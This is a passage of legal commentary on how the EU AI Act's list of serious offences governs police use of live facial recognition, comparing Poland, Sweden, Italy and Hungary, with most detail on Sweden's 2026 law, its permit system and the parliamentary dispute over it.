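The Polish definition of terrorism, on the other hand, could add many more offences. It covers any offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years if the offender meant to seriously terrorise many people, coerce a public authority, or seriously disrupt a country's political system or economy. Nobody can list in advance every act that this includes. Arson, which the legislators left out of Annex II, could count as terrorism if someone burned down a warehouse to put pressure on the government, but police would need evidence of that motive as well as of the arson.

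Marciniak calls the resulting scope "exceptionally wide", but the study also describes all the offences as extremely serious. It recommends that Poland write its own rules, partly to settle what counts as terrorism. Article 5(5) requires such rules before police can use real-time biometric identification, so the 37 articles show only what a Polish law could cover.

### When the label and the sentence point in different directions

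Suppose a factory manager has solvents poured into a river. Annex II lists environmental crime, but police may not use live identification to find the manager if the national maximum sentence for this offence is three years. In a neighbouring country where the maximum is five years, the same act would qualify. A parliament can therefore widen the use of live identification by raising the maximum sentence for a listed offence, without debating live identification itself.

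Fraud is not on the list, so a man who cheated thousands of pensioners out of their savings would not be covered, even if the maximum sentence were ten years. Even the broad Polish definition of terrorism would not cover him if he only wanted money.

The opposite problem arises with minor cases of a listed offence. If a student sells a few grams of cannabis in a country where drug dealing carries up to ten years in prison, the sale passes both tests, although no court would impose a sentence near the maximum.

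The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar rule in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a 2022 ruling on the directive that lets governments analyse air passengers' data. The directive covers listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Court pointed out that a threshold based on the maximum sentence can cover ordinary crime, depending on how a country sets its penalties. It left the threshold in place but required member states to ensure they used the data only against serious crime.

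The ruling does not directly bind courts on live identification. The AI Act's threshold is a year higher, and an independent authority normally checks each use. But the same reasoning applies, because the four-year threshold still refers to the maximum sentence for an offence. A judge asked to approve a search for the student should therefore consider what the student did and refuse.

### Sweden: a law that refers to the whole list

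Sweden's law has been in force since 1 July 2026. The official text, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), allows police to search for a suspect or convicted person if the offence is one "referred to in Annex II" and its penalty range includes four years or more in prison. It does not list the Swedish offences that qualify.

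The Swedish government explained this choice in *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), the draft bill it sent for legal review. Some entries have obvious Swedish counterparts, such as murder, rape, hijacking and gross environmental crime. Other Swedish offences count only on certain facts. For example, a gross drug offence must have involved trade, and a robbery must have been armed. The government thought these questions were better left to whoever decides on permission in each case. A reference also stays up to date when parliament creates offences or raises sentences.

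The Swedish Prosecution Authority had asked for a list of Swedish offences in its comment on an earlier draft, *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Åklagarmyndigheten, 2025). It argued that decisions will often be urgent, and that the authorities will have to write a list themselves if parliament does not. The Swedish Bar Association (Advokatsamfundet, 2025) added that Article 5(5) requires national law to specify the offences, and that the public would struggle to find an annex to an EU regulation and work out which Swedish crimes it covers. These objections are persuasive, because in an emergency the first person to interpret Annex II may be a police officer with only a few minutes to do so.

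Differences between translations make the officer's task harder. The English version of the list includes "organised or armed robbery", but the Swedish version has "organised theft or armed robbery", so the Swedish government considers that gross theft and burglary can qualify if they are organised. Under the English text they would not, and the European Commission treats burglary as outside the list. All language versions of EU law are equally authentic, so a Swedish court could not settle the matter by reading the Swedish one alone. Until the Court of Justice rules, a real-time biometric search for a burglary gang in Sweden would be legally risky.

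Sweden's Chancellor of Justice, the government's chief legal officer, read the Act's sentencing rule as requiring a *minimum* sentence of four years, which would have excluded many of the offences. The government rejected this reading, citing the Commission's guidelines and the English wording, "for a maximum period of at least four years".

Swedish law also covers attempts, preparation and conspiracy where these can themselves lead to four years in prison. An attempt can carry the same maximum as the completed offence. For preparation and conspiracy, the sentence can exceed two years only if the completed offence carries six years or more. If a listed offence has a maximum of five years, police may therefore search for someone who attempted it but not for someone who only prepared it. Annex II mentions none of these forms, but the government argues that they are crimes in their own right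 under Swedish law. This argument is easy to accept for attempted murder but harder for conspiracy, which is further from the wording of the list.

### Sweden: suspicion, permission and notice

Police must have reasonable suspicion, meaning concrete circumstances of some strength that point to the person. An earlier draft required only that the person "may be suspected", which can rest on fairly weak evidence. The government raised the standard after several authorities objected that it fell below the AI Act's. The Green Party wanted the next higher standard, probable cause, because the method is so intrusive and can produce errors.

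Who gives permission depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Who applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating or prosecuting a crime | Prosecutor | Court |
| Preventing or detecting crime | Police | Prosecutor |
| Enforcing a sentence | Police | Prosecutor |

A court therefore decides on searches under Annex II while the case is open, and a prosecutor decides once the person has been convicted. Court approval fits the EU standard of independence well, since the prosecutor running the investigation cannot approve the search. Approval by a prosecutor is more open to challenge, particularly if that prosecutor also worked on the case.

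The Bar Association and the Left and Green parties wanted courts to decide every application. The Prosecution Authority wanted prosecutors to decide them all, arguing that prosecutors are independent of the police and can act faster than courts. Parliament's Justice Committee (Justitieutskottet) supported the government's split in its May 2026 report, *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*. It accepted that prosecutors normally decide on investigative methods and that courts have little experience of intelligence work.

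The court procedure is in writing, and nobody represents the interests of the person sought. In cases of secret camera surveillance, Swedish courts do appoint a public representative to argue for privacy. The Bar Association saw a risk of conflict with the right to a fair trial. The government replied that live identification is less intrusive than secret surveillance, because it only processes images that police can already see. It also said that decisions must be quick, but the Bar Association had already pointed out that secret surveillance can be just as urgent. The argument about existing images is also weaker than it seems, because the AI Act bans comparing faces, not filming them.

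Each permit must name the person, purpose, period and area. It can last at most one month. The area may be no larger than absolutely necessary, but it could still be very large, although the European Commission advises against covering even a whole city. The Prosecution Authority welcomed a statement in the earlier draft that a permit might sometimes have to cover the whole country. Westerlund's Green Party motion, *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150*, criticised the government for leaving this possible.

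Sweden keeps the AI Act's 24-hour rule for urgent cases. If an urgent search ends before anyone has decided whether to authorise it, a court or prosecutor must still examine whether it was justified, and police must delete the data if it was not. Otherwise, short searches might escape review.

Sweden goes further than the AI Act in requiring that people be notified. A person whom police identify or locate during an investigation or prosecution must be told as soon as this would not harm the purpose of the search. Secrecy can delay the notice, and after eighteen months the authorities make a final decision on whether to give it. The duty does not cover prevention or the enforcement of sentences, nor people whom the cameras only scanned. The Prosecution Authority opposed the duty as burdensome and unnecessary, while the Left and Green parties wanted to extend it to prevention.

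The Swedish law does not yet include one EU safeguard, the duty to register the system. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:000) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026) adds this duty, but takes effect only on a date the government chooses.

### The political dispute and the plans for Malmö

The Centre Party wanted parliament to reject the whole bill, citing the Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills before parliament considers them. The Council had found that the proposal went considerably further than was needed to fight shootings and bombings, the government's main reason for it. Annex II helps explain this criticism, because a law that refers to the whole list covers environmental crime as well as gang murders.

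The Justice Committee answered that the bill stayed within the AI Act, that organised crime threatened society as a whole, and that police could use the method only when absolutely necessary. The first argument is weak, because the Act lets each country choose a shorter list. The necessity requirement is a better answer, but it leaves the limits to be decided case by case.

The Left and Green parties also proposed that the law expire after about five years unless an evaluation supported keeping it. The government rejected an expiry date but promised a review starting about three years after the law took effect. The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, recorded no objection in the committee's report.

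Police in southern Sweden planned to start live identification in Malmö in autumn 2026 (Gräsberg, 2026, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*). Jimmy Lindin, who heads their section for camera surveillance and analysis, hoped it would help them catch more contract killers. Organised burglary would test the Swedish law much more than contract killing, which is one of the clearest cases for Annex II.

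### Italy: live cameras and recorded footage

Italy's government drafted a decree on police use of facial recognition in July 2026. The European Commission warned it about the draft, and the government approved a changed version on 4 August. According to press reports, live use was expected to begin by October.

Annex II limits what an Italian decree may allow on live cameras but not on recorded footage, which is covered by Article 26(10) of the AI Act, and that article has no list of offences. Police searching recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a judicial or administrative authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need permission when they are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

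Italian police looking for a fraudster could therefore search last week's station recordings without consulting Annex II, but no Italian decree could allow the same search on live cameras. National rules on recordings matter even more until Article 26(10) applies.

### Hungary: petty offences and the meaning of "real-time"

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament changed the law on assemblies so that police could ban Budapest Pride. Taking part in a banned assembly became a petty offence, punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The same package allowed police to use facial recognition for all petty offences.

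Attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence, and the penalty is a fine. If the Hungarian system counts as real-time identification, using it to identify people at the march is illegal under the AI Act, whatever Hungarian law permits. The dispute is therefore about whether the system works in real time.

Hungarian police send a still image to a state forensic institute, which compares it with a database of facial images. This can be seen as after-the-fact identification, because someone first records the image and then makes a separate request. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other groups argued that it counts as real-time under the Act, which allows for short delays, because police could send images and receive matches during a demonstration.

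The European Commission's test is whether the person has probably left the place. This supports the critics if police get their results during the march, and the other side if police go through the recordings days later to send out fines. The same equipment could be used legally or illegally, depending on how quickly the institute replies.

Even identification that isn't in real time could become a legal problem for Hungary once Article 26(10) applies. It forbids untargeted police searches with no link to a criminal offence, criminal proceedings, a threat of crime or a missing person. Hungary could argue that a petty offence counts as a criminal offence here, but that would be a strained reading of a rule meant to restrict surveillance.

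### Other national laws

Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* places Sweden among a growing number of European states that permit police to use the technology. These states may not all use Annex II. The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 to allow live identification, mainly to find missing people and victims and to avert serious threats, which fall under the first two exceptions. In July 2026, Finnish authorities were still consulting on a draft about remote biometric identification.

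It is difficult to count exactly how many countries have adopted such rules. Governments must notify the Commission of their rules within 30 days of adopting them, but Article 5 does not require the Commission to publish a list of the countries that have done so.
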